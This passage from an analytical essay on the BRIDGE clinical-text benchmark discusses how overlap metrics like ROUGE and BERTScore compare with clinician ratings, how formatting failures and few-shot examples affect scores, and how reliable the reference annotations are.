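| Names, dates and other identifying details (2014) | 0.701 | 0.704 |

The rule made almost no difference for identifying details, probably because a name or a date has an obvious beginning and end. For drugs and side effects, it changed the score by nine points. The systems in the original 2018 competition averaged 0.805 under relaxed matching. The model did equally well under that rule, but comparing its exact score with the 0.805 average would make it look clearly worse.

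The better matching rule depends on how the output will be used. Relaxed matching is enough for a hospital that wants to count patients with chest pain, because it doesn't matter whether the model included "on exertion". A hospital that wants to remove names before sharing its notes needs strict matching, because a program that marks only the first name leaves the surname in the text. Relaxed matching can also hide a clinical error by giving credit for "cancer" when the note says "family history of cancer", which is about the patient's relatives.

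Wu and colleagues do not mention partial credit when they describe BRIDGE's extraction metrics. The output templates omit positions, so the program has to compare the words themselves. The matching rule probably matters most in tasks where annotators marked long phrases.

### Comparing free text with a reference

For answers to patients and summaries, there is no list of labels to check. Instead, the program measures how much the model's text resembles the reference text. BRIDGE's main metric for this is based on ROUGE, a family of scores that count shared words and word sequences. An n-gram is a sequence of *n* consecutive words, so "of pneumonia" is a 2-gram. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses pairs:

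$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{shared } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the reference}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{shared } n\text{-grams}}{n\text{-grams in the reply}}$$

The F-measure combines the two as F1 does. ROUGE-L replaces the shared n-grams with the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. ROUGE-average is the mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L.

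Here is what happens when the reference is "no evidence of pneumonia", using F-measures:

| Reply | Meaning | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| evidence of pneumonia | Opposite | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| no sign of pneumonia | Same | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| lungs are clear | Similar | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All three words of the first reply appear in the four-word reference, so its ROUGE-1 precision is 3/3 and its recall is 3/4. It gets the highest score of the three replies, even though a doctor reading it would think the patient may have pneumonia. In a long summary, a missing "no" would barely change the score.

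BLEU-4 comes from machine translation. It combines the precision for sequences of one to four words, written *p*₁ to *p*₄, and applies a penalty if the reply is shorter than the reference:

$$\text{BLEU-4} = BP \times (p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

The penalty *BP* is 1 if the reply is longer than the reference. Otherwise it is $e^{1-r/c}$, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* is the length of the reply. Because the four precisions are multiplied, a reply with no matching four-word sequence scores zero unless the software applies a correction. Without one, all three replies in the table would score zero, including the accurate ones.

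BERTScore was designed to recognize paraphrases. A language model called BERT converts each word, or part of a word, into a list of numbers that reflects how the text uses it. The program then pairs each word in the reference *x* with the most similar word in the reply *y*:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x}\;\max_{y_j \in y}\;\text{similarity}(x_i, y_j)$$

Precision works the same way in the other direction, and an F-measure combines the two. "Sign" can now match "evidence" fairly well, but a reversed sentence can still score high because most of its words have close matches in the reference.

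Wu and colleagues report that ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore generally showed the same trend, and that they chose ROUGE-average because it separated the models more clearly. ROUGE also spread texts further apart in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, which compared notes physicians had written with a model's help to the physicians' manual notes and to the model's drafts. ROUGE-L was 0.69 against the manual notes and 0.83 against the drafts, while BERTScore was 0.93 and 0.97.

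A wider spread of scores makes models easier to rank on a leaderboard, but it does not show that the ranking is correct. Agreement among the three metrics is also weak evidence, because they all compare the reply with the same reference, so any flaw in the reference affects all three. In *ECG-LLM* (2025), a study of questions about electrocardiography, a fine-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters beat the much more capable Claude Sonnet 3.7 on ROUGE, BLEU and BERTScore. Fine-tuning may have taught the small model facts, or it may have taught it to phrase answers like the references, and these metrics cannot distinguish the two.

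The organizers of MultiClinSum, a competition in summarizing clinical cases, made the opposite choice from BRIDGE and ranked teams by BERTScore, because a good summary may use different words from the reference (*Overview of BioASQ 2025*, 2025). The following year they still ranked teams by BERTScore and added grades from a language model (*Overview of BioASQ 2026*, 2026).

### Recall or F-measure?

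The rouge_scorer library that Wu and colleagues used returns three values for ROUGE (precision, recall and F-measure), as the source code of string2string, a package built on it, shows. The user has to pick one. Wu and colleagues write that ROUGE-average captures "the recall" of words and sequences, but they do not specify which value they averaged. Usage elsewhere does not settle the question, because *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) defines ROUGE as recall, whereas BSC's *Metrics Explanation*, the scoring guide for the later MultiClinSum competition, specifies F1.

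Recall and F-measure can differ greatly. In an example from Lightning AI's software documentation, a generated text has a ROUGE-1 recall of 0.60 but an F-measure of 0.05, because it is about 25 times as long as the reference. If BRIDGE uses recall, extra text can raise a model's score but never lower it, which gives wordy models an advantage in question answering and summarization. If it uses the F-measure, each extra word that the doctor did not write lowers the score. Anyone comparing BRIDGE's text scores with those of another benchmark should first check the scoring script to see which measure it uses.

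A ROUGE score is not a percentage of correct content. The best zero-shot scores in BRIDGE were 18.4 for question answering and 34.7 for summarization. These scores alone don't support Wu and colleagues' interpretation that models face significant challenges in generating clinical text. Two good doctors can answer the same patient in quite different words, and BRIDGE has no human baseline to show what ROUGE score a second doctor would get. For comparison, the model-written discharge summaries in *Automated generation of discharge summaries* scored 0.25 on ROUGE-1, 0.06 on ROUGE-2 and 0.24 on ROUGE-L, an average of about 0.18. Their BERTScore was 0.64. Neither metric measures how many of the summaries a hospital could use.

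### Do clinicians agree with overlap scores?

Researchers can test these metrics by having clinicians rate the same texts and checking whether the two sets of scores rank the texts similarly. The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

Earlier correlations were mostly weak. *Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models*, a systematic review, reports that ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.22 with the completeness of clinical summaries and 0.16 with their correctness. The correlation was higher, at 0.40, for the conclusions of PET scan reports.

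In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) put 25 questions about rare disorders of the lymphatic system to seven models. Three specialist physicians rated the accuracy of all 175 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them, and their ratings agreed closely. GPT-4's answers got the highest ratings, so the team used them as references and scored the other 150 against them. The correlation with the physicians' ratings was 0.33 for ROUGE-L, 0.36 for BLEU and 0.41 for BERTScore. When GPT-4 graded the answers with access to the references, the correlation was 0.76.

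*MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study, with 16,041 expert judgments of answers to patients' questions in English and Chinese. Some questions came with photographs of skin problems or wounds, and two practising doctors rated each answer to the English versions of these. For the Chinese material, one person with medical school training judged how well each answer agreed with the reference. Overlap metrics should match those judgments more easily, because they also compare answers with a reference.

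| Texts | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Best model used as a grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare diseases, English (Zhao and colleagues) | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.76 |
| Skin problems, English (Yim and colleagues) | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| General health questions, English | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Wounds, English | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Skin problems, Chinese | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Online consultations, Chinese | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.31 |
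| Wounds, Chinese | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.39 |

ROUGE-L did poorly throughout, and for the Chinese wound questions it was no better than chance. BERTScore did better in every row and matched or beat the model graders in three of them, so the advantage of model graders is less uniform than Yim and colleagues suggest in their summary. Their results also cast doubt on averaging the ROUGE scores, as BRIDGE does, with equal weight on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. ROUGE-2 agreed with the raters better than ROUGE-1 did in all six of their sets, sometimes by a wide margin (0.41 against 0.18 for the Chinese skin questions).

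These correlations apply to single answers, whereas a benchmark ranks models by their averages over hundreds of answers. Random errors partly cancel out in an average, so a metric that is poor at judging one reply might still put the models in roughly the right order. Errors do not cancel, however, if the metric consistently gives higher scores to one style of writing. Zhao and colleagues concluded that the overlap metrics' rankings did not align with the physicians', although the published averages for ROUGE-L look a little better than that. ROUGE-L put 11 of the 15 pairs among the six models in the same order as the physicians and ranked the same model first, but it placed Gemma 2 last and the physicians placed it fourth. Six models and 25 questions are too few to show whether its averages rank models reliably.

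The most favourable recent evidence comes from radiology. *Bridging the Skill Gap in Clinical CBCT Interpretation with CBCTRepD* (2026) compared BLEU and ROUGE-L with experts' assessments of reports on three-dimensional dental scans. In absolute value, the correlations were 0.53 to 0.56 with clinicians' order of preference and 0.45 to 0.48 with their ratings of medical safety. Scan reports use many standard phrases, so two correct reports often look alike. This may explain why the metrics did better on these reports and the PET reports than on replies to patients. If so, a ROUGE score is more informative for some of BRIDGE's text tasks than for others.

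### When the reference contains more than the input

Comparing a model's summary with a doctor's assumes that both had the same information. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, using 200 hospital stays from MIMIC-III, an earlier release of the Boston database. They had two models write discharge summaries from the notes for each stay. Another model then broke the doctors' summaries into 33,522 facts and checked each one against the notes.

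Only 18.8% of the facts in the physicians' summaries had support in the notes, compared with about 65% of those in the models' summaries. The physicians' unsupported facts may have come from decisions made on the day of discharge, conversations with the patient or the physician's own synthesis. A model that reproduced every supported fact would still miss about four-fifths of the reference.

Dua and colleagues then measured how much each model agreed with the physician, separately for supported and unsupported facts. ROUGE-L and BLEU-4 scores followed agreement on the unsupported facts more closely than agreement on the supported ones. A higher score could therefore mean that a model had guessed more of what the physician would write, whereas a hospital would want it to report what the notes contain. However, a language model made all the judgments about facts and support, and there were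 no clinician ratings to check them against. The share of unsupported facts would also differ in a task that gave the model more of the record.

### Why benchmark builders still count words

The main argument for overlap metrics is that experts can't rate enough answers by hand. The BRIDGE experiments involved 39.5 million model responses, and no group of clinicians could read even a small fraction of the free-text ones. *“Small” Large Language Models in the Hospital*, an evaluation on real hospital data, used a version of ROUGE with a penalty because expert ratings would have taken too long and too few experts were available. It also argues for counting exact words in medical text because paraphrasing a critical term can introduce an error that a meaning-based similarity score might not detect.

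Overlap scores are also easy to reproduce and cost almost nothing to compute. With the same software and settings, two texts will get the same ROUGE score on any computer, even ten years from now. A model that grades answers needs its own validation, and its developer may change or withdraw it. That would make old and new scores hard to compare, which is a serious problem for a leaderboard that adds models every few months.

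These are good reasons to keep calculating ROUGE, but not to read much into a gap of one or two points between models. A modest amount of clinical review would make the scores much easier to interpret. Zhao and colleagues estimated how far each metric could be trusted on their questions with three physicians and 175 answers. If clinicians reviewed a similar sample from each of BRIDGE's question-answering and summarization tasks, the results would show where word overlap is an acceptable substitute for their judgment and where the benchmark needs a different main metric.

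## How much of a score reflects following the format?

When a BRIDGE scoring script cannot read a reply, the model loses credit even if the answer is correct. This hardly affected the strongest models' results, because almost all of their answers were readable, but it affected small models and several medical models much more. Unreadable answers explain only part of the change in results when the prompt changed.

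### What an unreadable answer costs

Wu and colleagues replace an unreadable answer with a random label if the task has a fixed list of labels, as in classification or NLI. In extraction, question answering and summarization, they count an unreadable answer as empty.

Suppose a share *v* of a model's answers is readable, which is the valid rate. The model gets a share *a* of the readable answers right, and the task has *k* labels. A random label is right one time in *k*, so the expected accuracy is:

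$$va + \frac{1-v}{k}$$

In extraction, an empty answer adds no false entries, so precision *p* stays the same. The model misses everything in that note, however. If the notes with unreadable answers contain as many entities as the others, recall falls from *r* to *vr*, and:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,p\,vr}{p+vr}$$

For free text, an empty answer gets a ROUGE score of zero, so the average is simply *v* times the score on readable answers. Here is the effect of a valid rate of 0.6:

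| Task | Score on readable answers | Expected score | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, two labels | 0.90 | 0.74 | 18% |
| Classification, ten labels | 0.90 | 0.58 | 36% |
| Extraction | 0.90 | 0.68 | 25% |
| Free text | 0.30 | 0.18 | 40% |

The same formatting error lowers the score more than twice as much for a summary as for a yes/no question, although a summary is the answer a person could most easily use without the template. A model that does worse than chance on a task would score higher by breaking the format.

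The rule also gives a useless model very different scores on different tasks. Meditron-7B, a medical model from the Swiss university EPFL, gave readable answers only 51% of the time. It averaged 42.4 on the four NLI tasks, where random guessing would give about 41.7 because two tasks have two labels and two have three. It scored 0.1 on both NER and event extraction. There is no sign that the model can reason about clinical statements or find drugs in a note, but someone comparing those scores might conclude that it can do the first and not the second.

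### How often models broke the format

Most models usually followed the template. Without examples, 88 of the 95 gave readable answers more than 80% of the time, and 53 did so more than 95% of the time. Of the seven below 80%, four were medical models and the other three were general models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and their count is the usual measure of its size.)

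The table shows the valid rates, in percent, of some models at the top, at the bottom and with unusual patterns.

| Model | No examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 99.4 | 98.9 | 99.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.2 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 94.4 | 96.5 | 99.9 |
| BioMistral-7B | 90.6 | 24.4 | 92.7 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 88.3 | 83.8 | 66.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.4 | 92.2 | 98.5 |
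| Llama-3.2-1B | 62.6 | 58.2 | 95.1 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 56.1 | 50.3 | 95.7 |
| Meditron-7B | 50.8 | 52.1 | 72.0 |

Even a few percent of unreadable answers can affect the ranking when models score close together. Gemini-2.0-Flash came sixth without examples, with 43.0 points, but 5.6% of its answers were unreadable. If those answers had been as good as its readable ones, it would have scored up to about 45.6. The same adjustment gives the leader, Gemini-2.5-Flash, about 45.3. These adjusted scores are slightly too high, because the random labels assigned to unreadable answers already earn some credit, but the order at the top may partly reflect how well models follow the format.

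Better formatting can also look like progress between model versions. Without examples, Llama-3.3-70B scored 39.9 and the older Llama-3.1-70B scored 39.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. The newer model's valid rate was 98.8%, compared with 94.5% for the older one. With five examples, both models' valid rates reached 99.7%, and the older model scored higher, 50.5 to 49.5.

These corrections are rough because Wu and colleagues published only one valid rate per model for each style of prompt, averaged over all 87 tasks. The open model gpt-oss-120b could have produced nothing readable on two whole tasks and still had its valid rate of 97.7%. It had the best score of all for text classification (70.9) but only 8.0 for question answering, where the best model got 18.4. Without valid rates for each task, we can't tell whether its doctor-style replies were poor matches for the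 references or the script failed to read many of them.

### Why five examples helped so much

Five solved examples raised the scores of 91 of the 95 models, 64 of them by more than 20%. The main possible reasons those models did worse without examples are that they broke the format, didn't know the annotators' rules, or lacked medical knowledge.

The third column below uses the valid rates to estimate how much format contributes to each score. It shows what each model would have scored if examples had raised its valid rate as observed without improving its readable answers.

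| Model | No examples | Estimate from better formatting alone | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 43.8 | 43.9 | 55.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 31.7 | 33.0 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.0 | 33.8 | 43.5 |
| Meditron-70B | 15.7 | 18.7 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12.7 | 19.3 | 24.4 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 14.2 | 24.2 | 33.1 |

By this estimate, better formatting accounts for about half of the gain for the two models that broke the template most often, a third for Llama-3.1-8B and about 1% for Gemini-1.5-Pro. The estimates for the weakest models could be much too high or too low. OpenBioLLM-8B scored 0.7 on NER without examples, so its unreadable answers may have been concentrated in extraction. If so, its average valid rate would be a poor measure of how much formatting lowered its extraction scores.

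The estimate for Gemini-1.5-Pro is much less uncertain because so few of its answers were unreadable. Even if all the unreadable ones had been perfect, its overall score would have risen by only about 0.6 points.

Medical knowledge is unlikely to explain much of the rest, because a model does not learn pharmacology from five completed drug lists. The main remaining explanations are the annotators' conventions and, in the free-text tasks, the style of the references.

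Normalization and coding is the main exception. Wu and colleagues report that accuracy stayed around 15% even with examples, which they attribute to a lack of coding knowledge. This is plausible because five examples can show only a handful of the thousands of ICD-10 codes, although strict scoring may also lower accuracy.

The four models that did worse with examples were all reasoning models with 20 billion parameters or fewer. The valid rate also fell sharply for two of them. Phi-4-mini-reasoning's fell from 88.3% to 66.9%, perhaps because the longer prompt made it omit the required ending more often. OpenThinker3-7B's valid rate rose from 80.3% to 89.1%, but its score fell from 19.8 to 13.0, so its valid answers must have become worse.

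### Telling models the annotators' rules

Putting the rules in the prompt tests the second explanation more directly. *Domain-specific versus general large language models* (Elvas and Carvalho, 2026) summarizes an experiment that did this with GPT-4. The researchers asked the model to extract clinical concepts from MTSamples, a collection of sample medical reports, and from VAERS, the US system for reporting problems after vaccination. They then gave it hints from the annotation guidelines, instructions based on an analysis of earlier errors, and solved examples. For comparison, they trained BioClinicalBERT, a much smaller model of an older type, on annotated data.

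| Relaxed F1 | MTSamples | VAERS |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 0.804 | 0.593 |
| GPT-4, improved prompt | 0.861 | 0.736 |
| BioClinicalBERT, trained on the task | 0.901 | 0.802 |

The improved prompt closed about 60% of the gap between GPT-4 and the trained model on MTSamples and about two-thirds on VAERS. GPT-4 did not change between the two runs, so a large part of its apparent weakness came from a prompt that didn't explain what the annotators wanted. The additions to the prompt included both rules and examples, and these figures don't show how much each contributed. The scores allow partial matches, so disagreements about where a phrase begins and ends can explain only a little of the gap.

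Elvas and Carvalho also describe a less encouraging study of German pathology and radiology reports. Four instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow written requests) with 4 to 12 billion parameters reached an F1 of only 0.178 to 0.228 at NER, although another passage in the review puts the top of the range at 0.30. German BERT models, which have an output layer for the task, reached 0.874 on the pathology reports and 0.778 on the radiology reports. Two human annotators agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.868 and 0.720, respectively.

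In the German study, precision was high and recall was very low. If precision were 0.9, for example, an F1 of 0.2 would mean that a model found only about 11% of the entities. The study interprets this as overcautious extraction, in which the models list a few correct entities and stop. But counting unreadable answers as empty would produce the same pattern, so precision and recall alone cannot distinguish overcautious extraction from formatting failures.

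BRIDGE includes two of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. Their valid rates without examples were 84% and 89%, so format problems alone would probably not reduce recall so drastically. Their average NER scores were also low, at 22.8 and 16.1 out of 100, while Gemini-2.5-Flash reached 49.4. The German result therefore seems typical of small models prompted without much guidance and shouldn't be applied to much stronger ones. The study suggests telling models to list more entities, which would be an easy way to test whether they had detected the missing ones.

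### Reasoning helps less once a model has examples

Qwen3 is a family of open models from Alibaba. Eight of them can run in a "thinking" mode, in which they reason before answering, or in a "non-thinking" mode. Wu and colleagues tested both modes, which makes the comparison unusually clean because the two results come from the same model.

| Model | No examples: thinking | No examples: non-thinking | Five examples: thinking | Five examples: non-thinking |
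|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 38.5 | 33.3 | 42.7 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.0 | 33.9 | 45.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40.2 | 36.8 | 46.8 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.0 | 39.3 | 47.4 | 48.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.6 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 48.7 |

Without examples, thinking mode raised the scores of all eight models by between 1.7 and 6.1 points. With five examples, it raised only one model's score, by 0.2 points, and at worst lowered a score by 1.9 points.

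The models may have used much of their reasoning to work out what kind of answer the task required, which the examples showed them directly. If the reasoning had mainly helped them understand the notes, it should have kept helping once the examples made the format and conventions clear. The averages may hide tasks where reasoning still helped, such as diagnosis.

### Why asking for step-by-step reasoning usually hurt

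The chain-of-thought prompt had a much worse effect than the thinking mode. It lowered the overall scores of most models. Only 11 improved, seven of them from the Qwen3 family, and the largest gain was 2.1 points. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a paradox in which written reasoning makes an answer easier to interpret but may make the model less reliable.

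Format is a plausible cause of the lower scores, because the script has to find the answer after a long passage of analysis. The valid rate fell for 62 models. The most extreme case was BioMistral-7B, a medical model, whose valid rate dropped from 90.6% to 24.4% as its score fell from 20.4 to 10.8. The random labels probably kept the score from falling further.

For stronger models, though, the explanation fails:

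| Model | Change in valid rate (percentage points) | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, thinking | −0.1 | −6.5 |
| GPT-4o | −0.5 | −3.5 |
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | −0.5 | −3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | −0.7 | −8.6 |

Nearly all of these answers were still readable, so their content must have matched the references less well. In the BRIDGE paper, Wu and colleagues suggest that models lack the medical knowledge to reason accurately over several steps and are more likely to invent facts along the way. Changes in wording could also contribute. A model that first writes that the woman in the invented note is "short of breath" may then list that phrase instead of "SOB" and lose credit for the entry, even though it understood her symptom.

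One BRIDGE result seems to suggest the opposite. Among 21 large models released in 2025, those that wrote longer reasoning under the chain-of-thought prompt tended to be more accurate at text classification in all four languages examined. However, this compares different models. The ones that write the most are mostly newer reasoning models, which may be more accurate for other reasons, so the trend does not show that asking a given model to write more would make it more accurate.

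### How sensitive are scores to the prompt?

In the chain-of-thought experiment, changing a single line of the prompt lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 6.5 points, more than the gap between first and twentieth place in the ranking without examples.

Asking for reasoning changes what the model has to do, so this is not a pure test of sensitivity to format. A purer test would present the same items in several templates that a person would regard as the same task, for example with the fields in a different order, or with each entity on its own line instead of after a semicolon. If a model's scores varied by three points across the templates, a one-point lead over another model would mean little.

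BRIDGE has only one template per task, so its results cannot be used to estimate how much of a score reflects following the format. The many wordings in PromptCBLUE are more useful for this, but they are spread across different items, and most vary the instruction more than the answer format. The effect of format matters for interpreting BRIDGE's published ranking because the top three models were within 0.6 points of each other when prompts included no examples, and another reasonable template could plausibly reverse their order.

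### Medical models as a test case

Developers make a medical model by training a general one further on medical text or questions. If missing medical knowledge were the main reason for low scores on BRIDGE, these models should beat the general ones they came from. If trouble following the format were the main reason, they might score lower than the general models at first but catch up when given examples.

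The table compares several medical models with general counterparts of the same size. Each cell gives the medical model's figure first.

| Medical model | General model | Score, no examples | Score, five examples | Valid rate, five examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | Gemma-3-27B | 40.8 / 39.9 | 52.0 / 49.5 | 99.9 / 99.9 |
| UltraMedical-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | 33.4 / 39.1 | 44.4 / 50.5 | 98.3 / 99.7 |
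| OpenBioLLM-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0 / 39.1 | 44.5 / 50.5 | 99.0 / 99.7 |
| UltraMedical-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 20.2 / 29.0 | 31.0 / 43.5 | 82.1 / 98.5 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 14.2 / 29.0 | 33.1 / 43.5 | 95.7 / 98.5 |
| MeLLaMA-70B | Llama-3.1-70B | 32.3 / 39.1 | 32.9 / 50.5 | 83.7 / 99.7 |
| MeLLaMA-70B | Llama-2-70B | 32.3 / 25.2 | 32.9 / 27.1 | 83.7 / 84.0 |
| Meditron-70B | Llama-2-70B | 15.7 / 25.2 | 32.1 / 27.1 | 90.2 / 84.0 |

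Format clearly explains some of the deficits. OpenBioLLM-8B was almost 15 points behind Llama-3.1-8B without examples and about 10 points behind with them. The effect was larger for Meditron-70B, which trailed Llama-2-70B by 9.5 points without examples but led by 5.0 with them. Its developers had continued training Llama 2 on medical text, without the broad practice in following instructions that the chat version received, and the examples showed it how to respond.

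But other gaps remain when almost every answer is readable. UltraMedical-70B and OpenBioLLM-70B were each about 6 points behind Llama-3.1-70B with or without examples. For UltraMedical-8B, the gap grew from 8.8 to 12.5 points. Even if its unreadable answers had been as good as its readable ones, it would still have been almost 6 points behind. In these cases, either the medical training damaged a general ability that clinical text requires, or the general model had some other advantage.

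In some pairs, the general model has that advantage because it is newer. MeLLaMA-70B came out in June 2024 but builds on Llama 2, from 2023. It looks like a failure next to Llama-3.1-70B, but it scored 7.1 points higher than Llama-2-70B without examples and 5.8 points higher with them. UltraMedical-70B and both OpenBioLLM models started from Llama 3, which is slightly older than the Llama 3.1 models in the table. Wu and colleagues give outdated starting models as one reason medical models lag behind, and the Llama 2 comparisons support this explanation.

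MeLLaMA-70B is also unusual in that examples hardly helped it, and its valid rate fell from 94.2% to 83.7%. The prompts may have been too long, since its starting model, Llama 2, can take in only 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) at once, and five solved examples from the longest BRIDGE task would add more than 10,000 words. However, Meditron-70B also started from Llama 2 and gained 16.4 points, so length cannot be the whole explanation.

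The cleanest comparisons are between a medical model and the general model it started from. MedGemma-27B, from Google, scored slightly higher than Gemma-3-27B without examples, although that difference could easily be chance. With examples, it led by a clearer 2.5 points. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B scored less than a point below Qwen2.5-72B, the model it started from, both with and without examples. Medical training thus made a modest difference for these two models and lowered UltraMedical-8B's score.

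The medical models had no advantage even at coding, the task type that seems to depend most on recalled facts. Without examples, MedGemma-27B scored 3.3, compared with 3.8 for Gemma-3-27B. UltraMedical-70B scored 3.2 and OpenBioLLM-70B scored 2.8, compared with 6.6 for Llama-3.1-70B. Knowledge may still matter. According to Wu and colleagues, medical models learn mostly from biomedical literature and question datasets, which contain few examples of how a hospital codes its patients. The models may have acquired a lot of medical knowledge, but not the kind this task requires.

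### Forcing a model to follow the format

A developer can enforce a template with constrained decoding, in which a program prevents the model from writing anything that doesn't fit the template.

A language model generates one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software normally picks the most probable one or draws one at random. In constrained decoding, a second program tracks which tokens the required format allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. The software then picks from the allowed tokens.

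Suppose the woman's note comes with three possible diagnoses: heart failure, pneumonia and asthma. The model might otherwise begin with "Based on the note", but the program forces it to write "Diagnosis:" and then allows only tokens that could begin one of the three names. If the model picks "heart", it must continue with "failure" and then end the answer. Similar rules can require every entry in a drug list to have a name, a dose and a route. They can also restrict terms to words that occur in the note, which would stop the model from replacing "SOB" with "shortness of breath".

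BRIDGE relied on written instructions. Constrained decoding would have brought valid rates close to 100%, except for answers that ran past the length limit. That might have raised OpenBioLLM-8B's score without examples from 14.2 to roughly 25, but it could have added less than a point for GPT-4o, whose valid rate was already 99.2%. In both cases the five examples helped more, because they showed the model what the annotators counted as an entity, which a format constraint cannot do.

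Constraints can also make answers less reliable. A model that has to give its label immediately cannot reason first, although a developer can avoid this by constraining only the final line. A more serious problem arises when the most probable reply is "The note does not say" but the format permits only "yes" or "no". The model will then return one of the two, and this unsupported answer will look exactly like a well-supported one. A format for clinical use should therefore include an option such as "cannot determine", even if the benchmark's labels do not.

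### Doesn't hospital software need the format too?

A benchmark builder could reply that following the format is part of the job. If a hospital wants to fill a database with drug lists from 10,000 discharge summaries, a correct list is useless unless the database can read it. A model with a valid rate of 56% would leave about 4,400 summaries without an entry, regardless of its medical understanding.

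A low valid rate describes a real failure when the model's output goes directly into other software, the developer can't change the prompt or constrain the output, and nothing checks or repairs the answers. It is also a fair warning, since a model that doesn't follow a simple template may not follow other instructions, such as to report only current drugs.

The reply is much weaker when a person reads the answer. A doctor who asks for the likely diagnosis can use "This looks like heart failure" as easily as "Diagnosis: Heart Failure". The reply also doesn't hold when the problem is easy to fix. Five examples raised the valid rate of OpenBioLLM-8B from 56.1% to 95.7%, which would cut the missing entries from about 4,400 to about 430. A developer could also constrain the output, ask the model again after a failure, or write a script that accepts more variation. And the hospital would use its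 own format, probably a common one such as JSON, so a model that has trouble with BRIDGE's semicolons wouldn't necessarily have trouble there.

Even where the reply is right, BRIDGE replaces an unreadable answer with a random label, whereas well-designed hospital software would report an error and someone would look at the note. An unreadable answer is therefore often safer than a readable wrong one, because the failure is visible. In a two-label task, BRIDGE gives an unreadable answer half a mark on average. That is too generous if the hospital needs an automatic answer, and it doesn't help a hospital that wants to know how well the model reads.

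Benchmarks could publish both the valid rate for each task, which measures how often software can use the output as it stands, and the score on readable answers, which measures how good those answers are. Wu and colleagues already have the data, since they calculated a valid rate for every experiment. The second number would need careful interpretation, because a model whose output is unreadable on the hardest notes would be judged only on the easier ones. Even so, a hospital could use the two numbers to tell whether to improve the prompt for a low-scoring model or choose a different one.

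## How reliable are the annotations that models are scored against?

Even when the scoring program can parse an answer, the reference annotation it compares the answer with may be wrong. Wu and colleagues kept the original labels for each dataset in BRIDGE, partly so that others could compare the results with earlier work. They list this as a limitation and explain that the benchmark was too large for clinicians to annotate again. Its scores therefore depend on annotation decisions that dozens of teams made under different rules.

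### What different labels can establish

Some labels record how an expert read a text, while others record what happened to a patient or what one doctor decided, so matching the label means different things in different tasks.

| Source of the label | Example in BRIDGE | What a match shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert's reading of the text | Medical experts marked brain scan reports for acute stroke | The model read the report as the experts did | Whether the patient really had a stroke |
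| An outcome in the hospital's records | The patient died, or stayed more than seven days | The model's forecast came true | Whether the forecast was reasonable given the note |
| A diagnosis in the patient's record | A physician at a Chinese hospital diagnosed one of ten diseases | The model agreed with the physician | Whether the physician was right |
| One doctor's reply or prescription | A doctor answered a question online | The model responded much as that doctor did | Whether a different response would have been worse |

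Expert annotations are the best basis for testing whether a model can read a record, because another expert can check each label against the same text.

Death is about as certain as a label can be, but length of stay is harder to interpret. BRIDGE's prompt defines it as the time "required by the patient's condition", whereas the label is the time the patient spent in hospital. A patient who is well enough to leave may have to wait for a nursing home place, and a very ill patient who dies on the second day has a short stay. A model that judged both patients' conditions correctly could still get both labels wrong.

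Hospitals often assign diagnosis codes for billing, so the codes in their databases may not match what patients had. BRIDGE relies on such codes less than its "Billing & Coding" category suggests. Radiologists coded the Spanish radiology reports for the dataset, and professional coders did the same for CodiEsp, a collection of Spanish case reports. But the Mexican labels for pneumonia and lung clots are based on ICD-10 classifications that probably came from the hospitals' own records.

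A single doctor's choice is the weakest reference. The first version of cMedQA, a Chinese consultation dataset in BRIDGE, has 54,000 questions and more than 101,000 answers from doctors, so many patients got more than one reply. In DialMed, the Chinese task with hidden drug names, the options include both paracetamol and Tylenol, a brand whose products contain it. A model that picks paracetamol when the doctor wrote Tylenol gets no credit.

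### Inter-annotator agreement and kappa

Inter-annotator agreement is how often people give the same answer when they label the same texts independently. Suppose two doctors each read the same 100 notes and mark the ones that describe heart failure. Each marks 10 notes, but only 5 notes are marked by both.

| | Reader B: yes | Reader B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Reader A: yes | 5 | 5 |
| Reader A: no | 5 | 85 |

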